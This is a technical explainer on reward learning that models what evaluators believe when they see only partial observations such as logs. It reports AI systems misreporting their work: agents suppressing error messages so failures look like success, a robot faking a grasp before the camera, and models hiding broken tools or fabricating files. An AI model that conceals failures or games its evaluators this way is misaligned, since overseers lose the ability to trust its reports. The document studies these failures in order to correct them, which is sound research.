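# Reward learning that models what evaluators believe about outcomes they did not see

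## Why feedback reports what the evaluator believed

Reward learning methods are machine-learning methods that infer what people want from their judgements of an AI system's behaviour, then train the system to do it. The best-known, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped to train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Reward learning usually assumes that evaluators saw everything the system did. Often they saw only a video from one camera, a log or a closing message, and filled in the rest. Naive learning treats their feedback as a judgement of what actually happened. Belief-aware learning also models what the evaluator believes happened, and applies the feedback to that outcome.

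OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, describes an early case in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. The robot ended up placing its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved, which was the right judgment given what they believed they were seeing.

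A training program that attributes this approval to what actually happened learns that hovering in front of the camera is good, whereas one that attributes it to what the evaluator believed happened learns that grasping is good. The click on "better" is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which event the approval should be attributed to. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses the same example with a ball as the object and concludes that if we knew what the person believes the AI did, we could assign the feedback to that believed behaviour.

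OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the image so that the evaluators could judge depth. Where such a fix is available, it is probably better, because the evaluator has less to guess. But someone had to notice the trick first, and the image lacked only depth information. Lang and Forré list later cases. In one, a language model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then believed a checklist was finished. In others, people short of time or expertise overrated a model's answers and programs. It is harder to say what a similar fix would be in these cases.

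### Learning a return from comparisons

A trajectory, written ξ, is the full sequence of states and actions that occurred. Its return, G(ξ), is its total value by the evaluator's standards. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions, and the aim of training is to find a policy whose trajectories have a high average return. For many tasks nobody can write G down, so the program has to infer it.

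*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled up learning from human comparisons, using pairs of clips one to two seconds long. The evaluator could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learned to assign values that would explain these choices, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then trained the policy to maximize that value. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

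Getting from choices to values requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann-rational choice, which statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(ξ preferred to ξ′) = σ(β(G(ξ) − G(ξ′))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any difference in return into a probability, and the positive number β sets how sensitive the evaluator is to that difference. With β = 1, the evaluator chooses a trajectory that is one point better 73% of the time and one that is three points better 95% of the time. If two trajectories have equal returns, the evaluator chooses each half the time. The evaluator therefore errs mostly when the returns are close.

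The formula also runs backwards. If p is the probability that the evaluator prefers ξ, then

G(ξ) − G(ξ′) = (1/β) · ln(p / (1 − p)).

With enough comparisons, p is known, and so is the difference in return. These differences determine the return of every trajectory relative to any one chosen as a reference. Only a constant added to every return remains unknown, and it does not affect the ranking of policies because it changes each policy's average return by the same amount. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved the underlying identifiability result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

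An evaluator who never erred would reveal only the order of the trajectories, but one whose errors follow the Boltzmann model also reveals how much better one trajectory is than another. This matters when outcomes are uncertain, because knowing the order of a gamble's prizes isn't enough to decide whether to take it. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. It also assumes that β is known. Real evaluators fit the formula loosely at best. Christiano and colleagues already amended it by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

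The formula also assumes that the evaluator knows which trajectories they are comparing, because the returns in it belong to trajectories. In the 2017 experiments, the person watched a rendered clip, while the reward model took the agent's observations and actions as input. This difference hardly matters for a backflip, but it caused the problem with the robot hand.

### An agent, an installation and a log

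In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the evaluator observes everything but keep the rest of the standard model, including Boltzmann choice. They acknowledge that this model of choice is false in practice, but they consider it optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad as those in the model.

In the main example, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only the log. The agent first installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card. It then has three options for CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running general computations on such cards. It can skip CUDA, install it with a command that logs both success and failure, or install it with a command that discards error messages. A successful installation appears in the log with either command, but a failure with suppressed errors leaves no trace.

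The drivers are worth 1 point to the evaluator, and a working CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r points. Lang and colleagues set r to 1 in their experiments. These values give the following returns.

| What happened after the drivers went in | CUDA entry in the log | Return G |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed, with or without suppressed errors | success message | 11 |
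| CUDA skipped | none | 1 |
| Installation failed, open logging | error message | −4 |
| Installation failed, errors suppressed | none | −5 |

Two quite different trajectories produce the same silent log, so an evaluator who reads it has to form a belief about which one occurred. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see a silent log, which we set to 0.5.

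In its simplest form, a belief model is a matrix B with a row for each observation o and a column for each trajectory ξ. The entry B(ξ | o) is the probability the evaluator gives to ξ after seeing o. The row for the silent log has 0.5 under "skipped" and 0.5 under "failed, errors suppressed". The row for the error message has a single 1, meaning the evaluator is certain which trajectory occurred. A success message doesn't show whether the agent had suppressed errors, but both possibilities are worth 11, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the evaluator's estimate.

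The example is small by design, but reports that omit a failure are common. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave eleven language models 200 tasks in environments with broken tools or with missing or misleading files, where the user would see only the agent's final report. When the file-reading tool did not work, the share of cases in which the agent failed to report this ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When a download failed, some models made up the file, saved it, and continued as if the download had worked. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5, one of the eleven, was the judge. The study tested finished systems and did not trace the behavior to their training, so it is evidence that unreported failures reach users, but not that reward learning causes them.

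### What naive learning infers

An evaluator who sees only a log has no single return to compare. In the model of Lang and colleagues, they value the log at the return they expect given their belief:

(B·G)(o) = Σ B(ξ | o) · G(ξ), summed over all trajectories ξ.

The expected return of the silent log is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. The evaluator then chooses between two logs by the Boltzmann formula, using their expected returns in place of their true returns.

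A naive learner takes the resulting choices and inverts the formula as before. The differences it recovers are differences between the expected values of logs, but it books them as differences between the returns of the trajectories behind the logs. If each trajectory always produces the same observation, which we can write O(ξ), the learner therefore arrives, up to a constant, at

G_obs(ξ) = (B·G)(O(ξ)).

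G_obs is the return the evaluator expects given what they could observe of ξ. In the example, G_obs is correct for a success (11) and for an open failure (−4). It assigns −2 both to skipping, whose true return is 1, and to a hidden failure, whose true return is −5. More data will not correct these errors, because the formula describes the limit of infinitely many comparisons.

Now suppose an attempt to install CUDA succeeds half the time. The average returns of the three policies are:

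| Policy after the drivers | True average return | Average under G_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Install with open logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install with errors suppressed | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The last figure is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2). Open logging is the best policy, yet an agent trained on G_obs will suppress its errors.

This happens even though the evaluator is suspicious enough to give even odds that a silent log conceals a failure. If s is the probability they assign to a concealed failure, a silent log is worth 1 − 6s to them and an open failure is worth −4, so hiding looks better whenever s is below 5/6. Naive learning would favor open logging only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a silent log concealed a failure. For a general penalty r on hiding, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), which does not depend on the chance of success. A larger penalty makes every silent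 log look worse, but only in proportion to the evaluator's suspicion.

The error arises because the evaluator's belief stays the same while the policy changes. Once the agent suppresses errors every time, every silent log hides a failure. An evaluator who knew this would value the silent log at −5 and the policy at 3.0, its true worth. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, the apparent and true averages would be equal for an ideal Bayesian reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy and how the environment works. They call that case unrealistic, and this seems right, since someone who knew the policy that well would have little need to read the logs.

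Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the point for present-day agents, which evaluators judge mainly by final outcomes. They express it as an inequality in which a worse policy can look best only if the evaluator's error favours it by at least as much as its true return falls short. Suppressing errors has a true return 0.5 points lower than open logging, but the evaluator's error favours it by 1.5 points, so the evaluator rates it 1 point higher.

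### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues classify the failures by the kind of error the evaluator makes. A trajectory's overestimation is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and its underestimation is the amount by which G_obs falls short of G. Each is zero otherwise. Both failures are defined relative to a reference policy, normally the truly best one.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if it makes the evaluator overestimate more on average and has a higher average return under G_obs. It shows *overjustification* relative to the reference policy if it makes the evaluator underestimate less on average but has a lower true average return.

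Suppressing errors in the example is deceptive inflation. The evaluator overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, or 1.5 on average, while open logging causes no overestimation. The definition involves only the evaluator's estimation errors and the apparent score, so it doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

Overjustification is less intuitive, because the evaluator ends up better informed. If the returns stay the same but the installation succeeds only one time in ten and the suspicion rises to 0.9, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. An open attempt averages −2.5, and one with errors suppressed averages −3.4. But stopping leaves a silent log, which this evaluator values at 1 − 6 × 0.9 = −4.4, while an open attempt still looks like −2.5 and a suppressed one like −2.86. Naive learning therefore trains the agent to run an installation that fails nine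 times in ten, just to produce a log showing that it hid nothing. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Lang and colleagues also prove that, when observations are deterministic, these are the only two ways a policy can be optimal under G_obs without being truly optimal. Compared with any truly optimal policy that is not itself optimal under G_obs, such a policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. A policy's apparent average return minus its true average return equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. Going from the truly best policy to the apparently best one raises the apparent return and lowers the true one, so this difference grows, which requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall. They argue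 that direct preference optimisation, a popular variant that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem because it also ends up fitting G_obs.

Belief-aware learning would instead include B in the formula that connects returns to choices. This is simple in the installer example, because the suspicion is a single number that determines everything relevant about B. Li and colleagues object that such methods need someone to specify the evaluator's possible beliefs by hand, and that these specifications do not carry over to the open-ended tasks agents now perform. Lang and Forré concede much of this. They acknowledge that people do not form probability distributions over entire state sequences, and for that reason they model beliefs about features of a trajectory instead. The objection is serious, but it applies only to the proposed solution. Li and colleagues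 agree that feedback reflects what the evaluator believed, and their own work starts from that premise.

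## Putting the evaluator's observations and beliefs into the likelihood

Belief-aware learning uses the same comparisons and training method as ordinary reward learning but changes the likelihood, the formula that connects them. The likelihood is the probability that a given return function would have led the evaluator to the choices they made.

### From the trajectory to the choice

In the model of Lang and colleagues, the agent first produces a trajectory ξ. The observation model P(o | ξ) then gives the probability that the evaluator sees the observation o when ξ occurs. In the installer example these probabilities are all 0 or 1, because each course of events leaves one particular log. A noisy camera would spread each trajectory over several possible pictures. Having seen o, the evaluator holds a belief B(ξ | o) about what happened, and this belief fixes the expected return (B·G)(o). Finally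 they compare two observations:

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′))).

With β = 1, the evaluator picks the silent log, worth −2 to them, over the error message, worth −4, 88% of the time.

P(o | ξ) describes what cameras and log files record during a trajectory, while B(ξ | o) describes what the evaluator believes happened, given that record. The two can be inconsistent: if an evaluator is wrong about what a command writes to the log, the mistake affects B(ξ | o) but not P(o | ξ).

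| Part | Status in belief-aware learning |
|---|---|
| Observations o and o′ | Data, if someone recorded them |
| The evaluator's choice | Data |
| Belief B(ξ \| o) | Assumed known |
| Boltzmann rule and its sensitivity β | Assumed known |
| Observation model P(o \| ξ) | Assumed known, but needed only in some cases |
| Return G | Learned |

The trajectory that actually occurred does not appear in the choice formula, so a hidden failure and an honest skip that leave the same log count as the same evidence. The learner does not need to know which one occurred. The observation model also drops out of the formula once someone has recorded o. The learner still needs that model when it has to build the evaluator's belief from first principles, or when nobody knows what the evaluator saw.

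*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) combines preferences, beliefs and partial observability without making this change. It also puts a belief between the trajectory and the reward model, but it assumes that each label follows the error-free difference in features between two trajectories. Belief error perturbs the features used for learning, but the evaluator still judges what really happened, so the robot hand in front of the camera would not fool them.

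### Building the belief of a Bayesian evaluator

Someone has to supply B. One way is to ask what a perfectly rational evaluator would conclude. Lang and colleagues give this evaluator correct knowledge of the starting state, of the environment's dynamics and of the observation model. The evaluator is unsure only about how the agent behaves, and expresses this as a policy prior B(π), a probability for each policy the agent might be following. Averaging over policies gives the prior probability of a trajectory,

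B(ξ) = Σ B(π) · P(ξ | π), summed over policies π,

and Bayes' rule turns it into a belief after the observation:

B(ξ | o) = P(o | ξ) · B(ξ) / Σ P(o | ξ′) · B(ξ′), summed over all trajectories ξ′.

The evaluator can also do this line by line while reading. They keep a weight for every combination of a policy and a history so far. When the next line of the log arrives, they update each weight as follows:

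new weight = P(next line | next state) × P(next state | current state, policy) × old weight.

The middle factor combines the policy's choice of action with the environment's response to it. After the last line, the evaluator rescales the weights to sum to 1 and adds them up over policies to get a belief about only the trajectory.

In the installer example, suppose the evaluator expects that, once the drivers are installed, the agent will skip CUDA 20% of the time, install it with open logging 40% of the time and install it with errors suppressed 40% of the time. Half of all installations succeed. A silent log comes either from a skip, with probability 0.20, or from a suppressed failure, with probability 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the suspicion that a silent log hides a failure is 0.5, the value used so far. If the evaluator instead thinks the three policies are equally likely, the suspicion falls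 to 1/3 and the evaluator values the silent log at −1. Naive learning would stop favouring concealment at 83% suspicion, which requires the evaluator to expect suppression ten times as often as skipping.

This construction is appealing because it reduces an entire matrix to one unknown, the policy prior. But it assumes the evaluator knows a lot, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge. Few people who read installation logs know the installer's true failure rate, and even fewer assign a probability to every policy.

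The theory works with any B whose rows are probability distributions. The evaluator can be gullible, paranoid or wrong about the software, as long as the learner knows in which way. In the robot example, the row for the misleading clip could have a 1 under "grasped the object" and a 0 under "hovered in front of it". An evaluator who gave hovering some prior probability should not be that certain, but the learner can still use the row. It then attributes the approval entirely to grasping.

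The formula is stricter about how the evaluator uses the belief. It assumes that they average returns over the belief and choose by the Boltzmann rule. Lang and colleagues call the averaging unrealistic for real people. An evaluator who marks down unclear logs simply because they dislike not knowing what happened is not averaging, and changing B generally will not fix the mismatch with the formula.

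### The belief as a grounding function

The choice formula is a special case of an older and more general one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a single account of the many ways people reveal what they want from a robot, including demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and switching it off. It treats each of these as a choice from a set of options, though the set may be implicit. For example, a person who leaves the robot running has chosen not to switch it off.

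The difficulty is that returns belong to trajectories, and an instruction or a press of a button is not a trajectory. Jeon and colleagues therefore introduce a grounding function ψ, which maps each option c to a trajectory or to a probability distribution over trajectories. The person then picks c with a probability proportional to

exp(β · expected return of ξ, with ξ drawn from ψ(c)).

Switching the robot off, for example, maps to the trajectory in which the robot does what it did up to that point and then stays still. An instruction maps to a uniform distribution over all the trajectories that satisfy it.

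Belief-aware learning is the case where the options are the two observations and the grounding is the evaluator's belief, so that ψ(o) = B(· | o). With only two options, dividing one exponential by the sum of both gives the sigmoid formula above. Lang and colleagues point out this connection.

Jeon and colleagues include ordinary comparisons in the same scheme, with the identity as the grounding, so each clip maps to the trajectory it came from. Seen this way, naive learning also has a belief model, which assumes that the evaluator always knows exactly what happened. Critics are right that belief-aware learning rests on an unverified assumption about the evaluator's mind, but so does the usual method, and the usual method's assumption is plainly false when evaluators judge an agent by its logs.

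The older framework also makes it easy to combine comparisons from evaluators who saw different things. Some might see the full terminal session and others only the log. Comparisons from the first group get a row with a single 1, those from the second get a row that spreads its weight over several trajectories, and both enter the same likelihood. This matters in the installer example.

Jeon and colleagues warn that an implicit set of options is risky, because nobody observes it directly and a wrong guess about it can make the inference wrong. The same warning applies to beliefs. In a comparison the options are visible, so the risk lies in the grounding rather than the choice set.

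### Training on believed outcomes

Lang and colleagues turn the formula into a training procedure by adapting the loss function of Christiano and colleagues. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Let the agent explore widely enough that every possible observation has some chance of turning up. Show the evaluator pairs of observations and store, for each pair, o, o′ and the choice.
2. Write down B and β. Training does not change either of them.
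3. Set up a reward model R_θ that scores single states, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters. The return G_θ(ξ) is the sum of the scores along ξ, with later states discounted if desired.
4. For each stored comparison, look up the rows of B for o and o′. Compute G_θ for every trajectory with a nonzero entry, average the results with the entries as weights, and put the difference between the two averages through the sigmoid. This gives the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers o.
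5. Take minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, average this over all comparisons, and adjust θ to reduce it.
6. Put B aside. Score full trajectories with G_θ and train the policy on those scores in the usual way.

Step 4 is the only substantial change from the standard method, which computes G_θ only for the two recorded trajectories. Multiplying by a fixed matrix is linear, so the loss remains differentiable and ordinary gradient methods still work.

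The gradient shows where the credit goes. Suppose for simplicity that every trajectory has its own adjustable return. Let μ be 1 if the evaluator chose o and 0 if they chose o′, and let P be the predicted probability of choosing o. One step of training then changes the return of each trajectory in proportion to

(μ − P) · (B(ξ | o) − B(ξ | o′)).

When the evaluator picks the silent log over the error message, a learner that models the evaluator's beliefs splits the credit equally between skipping CUDA and the hidden failure, and assigns all of the blame to the visible failure. A naive learner whose records show that the agent hid a failure assigns all of the credit to that failure.

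Step 6 is easy to get wrong. The program should use the evaluator's beliefs only to interpret feedback, not to score behaviour. If it also passed G_θ through B during policy training, it would score each trajectory by what an evaluator would expect from its log. That would be equivalent to using G_obs and would reward concealment again. The reward model therefore needs the full trajectory, even though the evaluator did not see it. This is often realistic for software agents, because the developer can record all their commands and results, but less realistic for outcomes that nobody measured.

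Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to represent any reward function, the returns that minimize the loss are exactly the feedback-compatible ones. The true return is always one of these, up to a constant, but there may be others. The result assumes that B and β are exactly right, and it doesn't cover how an error in B would affect the learned return.

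Unlimited data is a strong assumption even for this small problem. The evaluator values a success message at 11 and a silent log at −2. With β = 1, they would prefer the silent log only about once in 440,000 comparisons, and the learner needs those rare choices to measure the 13-point gap directly. A less sensitive evaluator, with a lower β, would choose the silent log more often, so the learner could measure the gap with fewer comparisons.

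### Correcting the installer example

With the error message fixed at −4, naive and belief-aware learning both infer from the comparisons that the silent log is worth −2. The naive learner stops there, while the belief-aware learner goes on to use the evaluator's even odds. Hold every other return at its true value, so that skipping CUDA is worth 1, and write x for the return of the hidden failure. Then

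0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × x = −2, so x = −5.

This is the true value. Suppressing errors now averages 3.0 and loses to open logging, which still averages 3.5.

The learner gets the same answer however suspicious the evaluator was, as long as it uses the correct value for that suspicion. If the suspicion is s, the silent log is worth 1 − 6s to the evaluator, and solving (1 − s) × 1 + s × x = 1 − 6s gives x = −5 for any nonzero s. The amount of data needed does depend on s, because solving for x requires dividing by s.

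| Suspicion s | Value of the silent log, which naive learning gives to the hidden failure | Corrected value of the hidden failure | Error in the corrected value if the log's value is off by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 | −5 | 0.2 |
| 1/3 | −1 | −5 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | −5 | 2 |

A trusting evaluator hardly considers the hidden failure when reading the log, so their choices contain little information about how bad it would be, and none at s = 0. The correction is therefore weakest for the evaluators who are easiest to deceive, even though they need it most.

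This result also depends heavily on holding the other returns at their true values. The equation has two unknowns, the return of skipping and the return of hiding, and the silent log determines only their average. If the learner gives each trajectory a separate return, starts both at zero and adjusts them only through this log, the gradient moves them together. Both end at −2, which is the naive answer. The learner needs something else to separate them, such as comparisons in which the evaluator watched the full session and could see that the agent had skipped CUDA.

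Without such help the correction can fail. With these same settings, the belief-aware learner that Lang and colleagues trained still chose to suppress errors, which they attributed to ambiguity that the comparisons left in the return. The calculation therefore shows how belief-aware learning corrects a return once the rest is known, but not that comparisons of logs alone would have been enough.

### Why the belief matrix does not scale

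The full version of the installer example has eight possible trajectories and five possible logs, because the agent may also stop at once or try CUDA before the drivers. The resulting matrix has 40 entries, most of them zero. The rest are determined by three numbers, which are the evaluator's suspicion after a log that shows only the drivers, their suspicion after an empty log, and their guess, after a success message, about which command the agent used. Even in this example, Lang and colleagues did not specify the belief in full generality, because they set the two suspicions equal to keep the algebra manageable.

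The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length. An agent that issues 20 commands, choosing each from ten alternatives, has 10^20 possible command sequences, even without counting the different results each command can have. If the log shows half of those commands, 10^10 sequences are still consistent with it.

Part of this problem is computational, and sampling would ease that part. The learner doesn't need every entry in a row of B if it can draw trajectories in proportion to the evaluator's belief and average their returns. Lang and colleagues suggest training a generative model of B to do this. But that model would need training data, and there is no existing record of which complete trajectories people had in mind when they read a log, if they had any in mind.

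Lang and Forré show that the matrix contains more than the learner needs. If the return is a sum of rewards for single steps, the belief affects the expected return only through the number of times the evaluator expects each kind of step to occur. For the silent log, the evaluator expects one driver installation and, on average, half a hidden failure. The drivers are worth 1 and a hidden failure costs 6, so the expected return is

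1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−6) = −2,

the same as before. A row of probabilities over whole trajectories has shrunk to a short list of expected counts, and the learner has lost nothing it could have used.

The reduction is large, because the list has one entry for each possible step and does not grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory. But a step is a complete description of the machine before and after a command, and a real computer has far too many possible steps for the list to be practical. Expected counts become manageable only when they cover a few things that are meaningful to the evaluator, such as "a failure went unreported".

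### When nobody recorded what the evaluator saw

So far the learner has known o. Lang and colleagues consider this reasonable when a program generates the observations, because it can pass the same log to the evaluator and to the learner. In the physical world the learner may know only which trajectories occurred and how likely each was to produce each observation. The choice probability it can measure is then an average over everything the evaluator might have seen:

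P(ξ preferred to ξ′) = Σ P(o | ξ) · P(o′ | ξ′) · σ(β((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′))), summed over all pairs o, o′.

Here the observation model enters the likelihood directly, and ignoring it distorts the result even if B is correct. An evaluator might skim the log and miss the error message half the time, in effect reading a silent log. If the two logs are still valued at −4 and −2, an evaluator comparing an open failure with a skip chooses the failure 12% of the time if they notice the message and 50% of the time if they miss it, because both logs then look the same. The overall rate is 31%, from which a learner that assumes the evaluator always notices the message will infer a gap of 0.8 points. A learner that accounts for the skimming can solve 0.5 × q + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.31, where q is the rate at which the evaluator chooses the failure when they notice the message. This gives q = 0.12 and the correct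 gap of 2.

This calculation undoes the averaging, and Lang and colleagues give a sufficient condition for doing so in general. Any assignment of numbers to observations gives each trajectory an average of those numbers under P(o | ξ). If no two assignments give the same averages for every trajectory, the learner can recover the choice probabilities for observations from those for trajectories. It then proceeds as if it had recorded the observations.

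The condition always holds when each trajectory produces a single fixed observation. The learner can then simply work out what the evaluator saw. It can fail when observations are random. In a counterexample with three trajectories and three observations, the probabilities are:

| | Observation 1 | Observation 2 | Observation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Trajectory 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
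| Trajectory 3 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The third row is the average of the first two. If the observations have the numbers 1, 1 and −3, all three averages are zero, as they would be if every number were zero. The rows all differ, so a person who could observe the same trajectory repeatedly would eventually work out which one it was. Even so, Lang and colleagues show that comparisons do not identify the return in a one-step problem with these probabilities and a Bayesian evaluator who considers all three outcomes possible.

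They also prove a more encouraging result for observations that are noisy versions of the trajectories. If the noise satisfies the condition above, and the evaluator is Bayesian with a prior that rules nothing out, then comparisons determine the return up to a constant, even if nobody recorded the observations. Random noise of this kind is therefore less harmful than a log that always omits the same thing. Different trajectories still produce different distributions of noisy observations, so enough comparisons can separate them. But a hidden failure and a skip produce the same log every time, so recording the log more carefully will not distinguish them.

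## How much of the true reward can be recovered when the beliefs are known

Suppose the learner has the correct belief matrix B and sensitivity β, a record of every log the evaluator read, and unlimited comparisons. The learner can then determine exactly how often the evaluator would prefer any log to any other. Lang and colleagues prove how much of the return G can be recovered from these preference rates. Depending on the problem, the learner may recover everything about G that matters for choosing a policy, or may still be unable to tell which policy is best.

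### What unlimited comparisons determine

A return function is feedback-compatible if it would have produced the same choice probabilities as G. A learner cannot tell compatible return functions apart from comparisons alone, so how much of G it can recover depends on how large the compatible set is.

The first is the kernel of B, written ker B. It contains every change G′ to the return that averages to zero under every row of B, where G′ assigns a number to each trajectory. For example, if the evaluator thinks two trajectories are equally likely after reading a log, adding 3 points to the return of one and subtracting 3 from the other does not change the value of that log.

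The second is im Γ, the image of Γ. The rule Γ turns rewards for single states into returns by adding them up along a trajectory, with later states discounted if desired. Its image contains every return function that some assignment of rewards to states can produce. Many return functions are not in the image, because a state's reward can't depend on what comes later. For example, if installing the drivers adds 1 point to a trajectory that ends in a visible failure, it must also add 1 point to one that ends in a hidden failure.

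The theorem says that a return function G̃ is feedback-compatible if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ lies in both ker B and im Γ, and c is a constant.

The proof first assumes that G̃ and G give the same choice probabilities. They then give the same differences in expected return between logs, because the sigmoid is one-to-one, so B·G̃ and B·G differ by the same constant c for every log. Each row of B sums to 1, so B maps a constant return to the same constant. Therefore B·(G̃ − G − c) = 0, which means G̃ − G − c is in ker B. It is also in im Γ, because G̃ and G both come from state rewards and a constant return comes from giving every state the same reward. Conversely, adding a member of the kernel and a constant to G doesn't change the choice probabilities, because the kernel member leaves B·G unchanged and the constant cancels when the evaluator compares two logs.

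The ambiguity is the intersection of ker B and im Γ. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine the return up to a constant, which is enough to train a policy. When the evaluator sees everything, B is the identity matrix and its kernel is zero, so the older result for full observation is a special case of the theorem. Lang and Forré later extended the idea of ambiguity to beliefs about features, and they call a belief model complete when it leaves no ambiguity.

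Reward learning has another ambiguity, potential shaping, which has long been known and is harmless. Shaping gives each state a number, its potential, and adds to the reward of each step the potential of the next state minus that of the current one. Along a trajectory, these additions cancel except for the potentials at the two ends. Under the usual technical assumptions, the remainder is the same for every trajectory, so shaping changes the rewards but not the ranking of policies. The ambiguity in the theorem can raise the return of one trajectory and lower that of another, and a policy can then earn more by making the first trajectory more likely.

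### Two free splits in the installer example

When each trajectory produces one fixed log and two trajectories share a log, ker B always contains nonzero vectors, because there are more trajectories than logs. In the full installer example, three of the five logs could each have come from two trajectories. A success message appears whether or not the agent suppressed errors. An empty log and a log that shows only the drivers can each mean that the agent stopped there or that it went on to try installing CUDA, failed, and hid the failure.

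The kernel therefore has three free directions, one for each shared log. What remains to check is which of them state rewards can produce.

The success message is the simplest case, and Lang and colleagues work it out. The two kinds of success are separate states, and each occurs only with this log. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, the learner can add 2 points to the silenced success and subtract 2 from the open one without changing any comparison. If success and failure are equally likely, suppressing errors then averages 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × (−5) = 4.0, and open logging averages 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−4) = 2.5. A learner that makes this shift therefore hides errors, even with the correct belief matrix and unlimited data. Any shift of more than half a point in the same direction has this effect.

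Their appendix does not examine the split between skipping CUDA and hiding a failure, but the belief matrix printed there settles it. The two open failures have unambiguous logs and are worth −4 with the drivers and −5 without, so the drivers are worth 1 point. Write a for the return of stopping at once and h for a hidden failure without the drivers. With the drivers, these become a + 1 and h + 1. If the evaluator's suspicion is s′ after an empty log and s after a log with only the drivers, the comparisons give the learner two numbers:

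(1 − s′) · a + s′ · h and 1 + (1 − s) · a + s · h.

If the two suspicions are equal, the second number adds no information, and the learner has one equation for two unknowns. If they differ, the learner can solve for both. With s = 0.5 and s′ = 0.25, the two logs are worth −2 and −1.5, and the only solution is a = 0 and h = −6, the true values.

Lang and colleagues assume equal suspicions and remark, in their analysis of naive learning, that unequal ones reveal no fundamentally different behaviour by the agent. In belief-aware learning, the assumption limits what the learner can recover, because it leaves a second split undetermined. The learner can recover more from an evaluator whose suspicion varies with the circumstances than from one who is equally suspicious of every silent log, but the split between the two kinds of success remains undetermined in both cases.

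The table shows three return functions that fit every comparison equally well when all the odds are even.

| | True return | Successes moved apart | Skip and hidden failure moved together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open success | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Silenced success | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| CUDA skipped | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Open failure | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Hidden failure | −5 | −5 | −2 |
| *Average for open logging* | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
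| *Average for suppressing errors* | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| *Average for skipping CUDA* | 1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The last column is G_obs, the return that naive learning infers. G_obs gives every trajectory behind a log the value the evaluator gave the log, so averaging it over those trajectories yields the same value. As long as the evaluator assigns probability only to trajectories that could have produced the log, G_obs fits the comparisons perfectly even under the belief-aware model. It could be ruled out only if it lay outside im Γ, but here some assignment of state rewards produces it. A belief-aware learner can therefore fit its data perfectly and return the naive answer, which makes it less surprising that the one Lang and colleagues trained on this example still suppressed errors.

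Moving the second split the other way makes skipping worth 4 and a hidden failure worth −8, so skipping looks best. Each of the three policies is optimal under some compatible return.

### Why the ambiguity vanishes in the NumPy example

In the second example of Lang and colleagues, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a numerical library. The default installation logs only errors, so a success produces no output. A verbose installation also logs successes, but the evaluator dislikes the long output. Compared with stopping after Python, a successful default installation earns 5 points, a successful verbose one earns 5 − r, and a failure of either earns −1. With r = 1 and a 50% chance of success, the default installation averages 2.0 points more than stopping, and the verbose one averages 1.5 more.

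The only ambiguous log is the one that shows Python and nothing more, which could mean that NumPy installed quietly or that the agent never tried to install it. The evaluator's trust is the probability they give to the quiet success, and they value the log at 5 times that probability. Naive learning favours the wrong behaviour at every level of trust. Above 0.3 it favours stopping after Python, which is deceptive inflation, because the evaluator credits the agent with a library it never installed. Below 0.3 it favours the verbose installation, which is overjustification, because the agent gives up a point on each success to prove that it did the work.

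Belief-aware learning can recover the whole return here. The kernel still has a free direction, the split between the quiet success and stopping, but state rewards cannot produce it. Three other trajectories leave logs with only one explanation. The agent can stop at once, try NumPy before Python and fail, or install Python and then fail at NumPy. Because rewards add up over states,

G(Python, then stop) = G(Python, then failure) − G(failure first) + G(stop at once).

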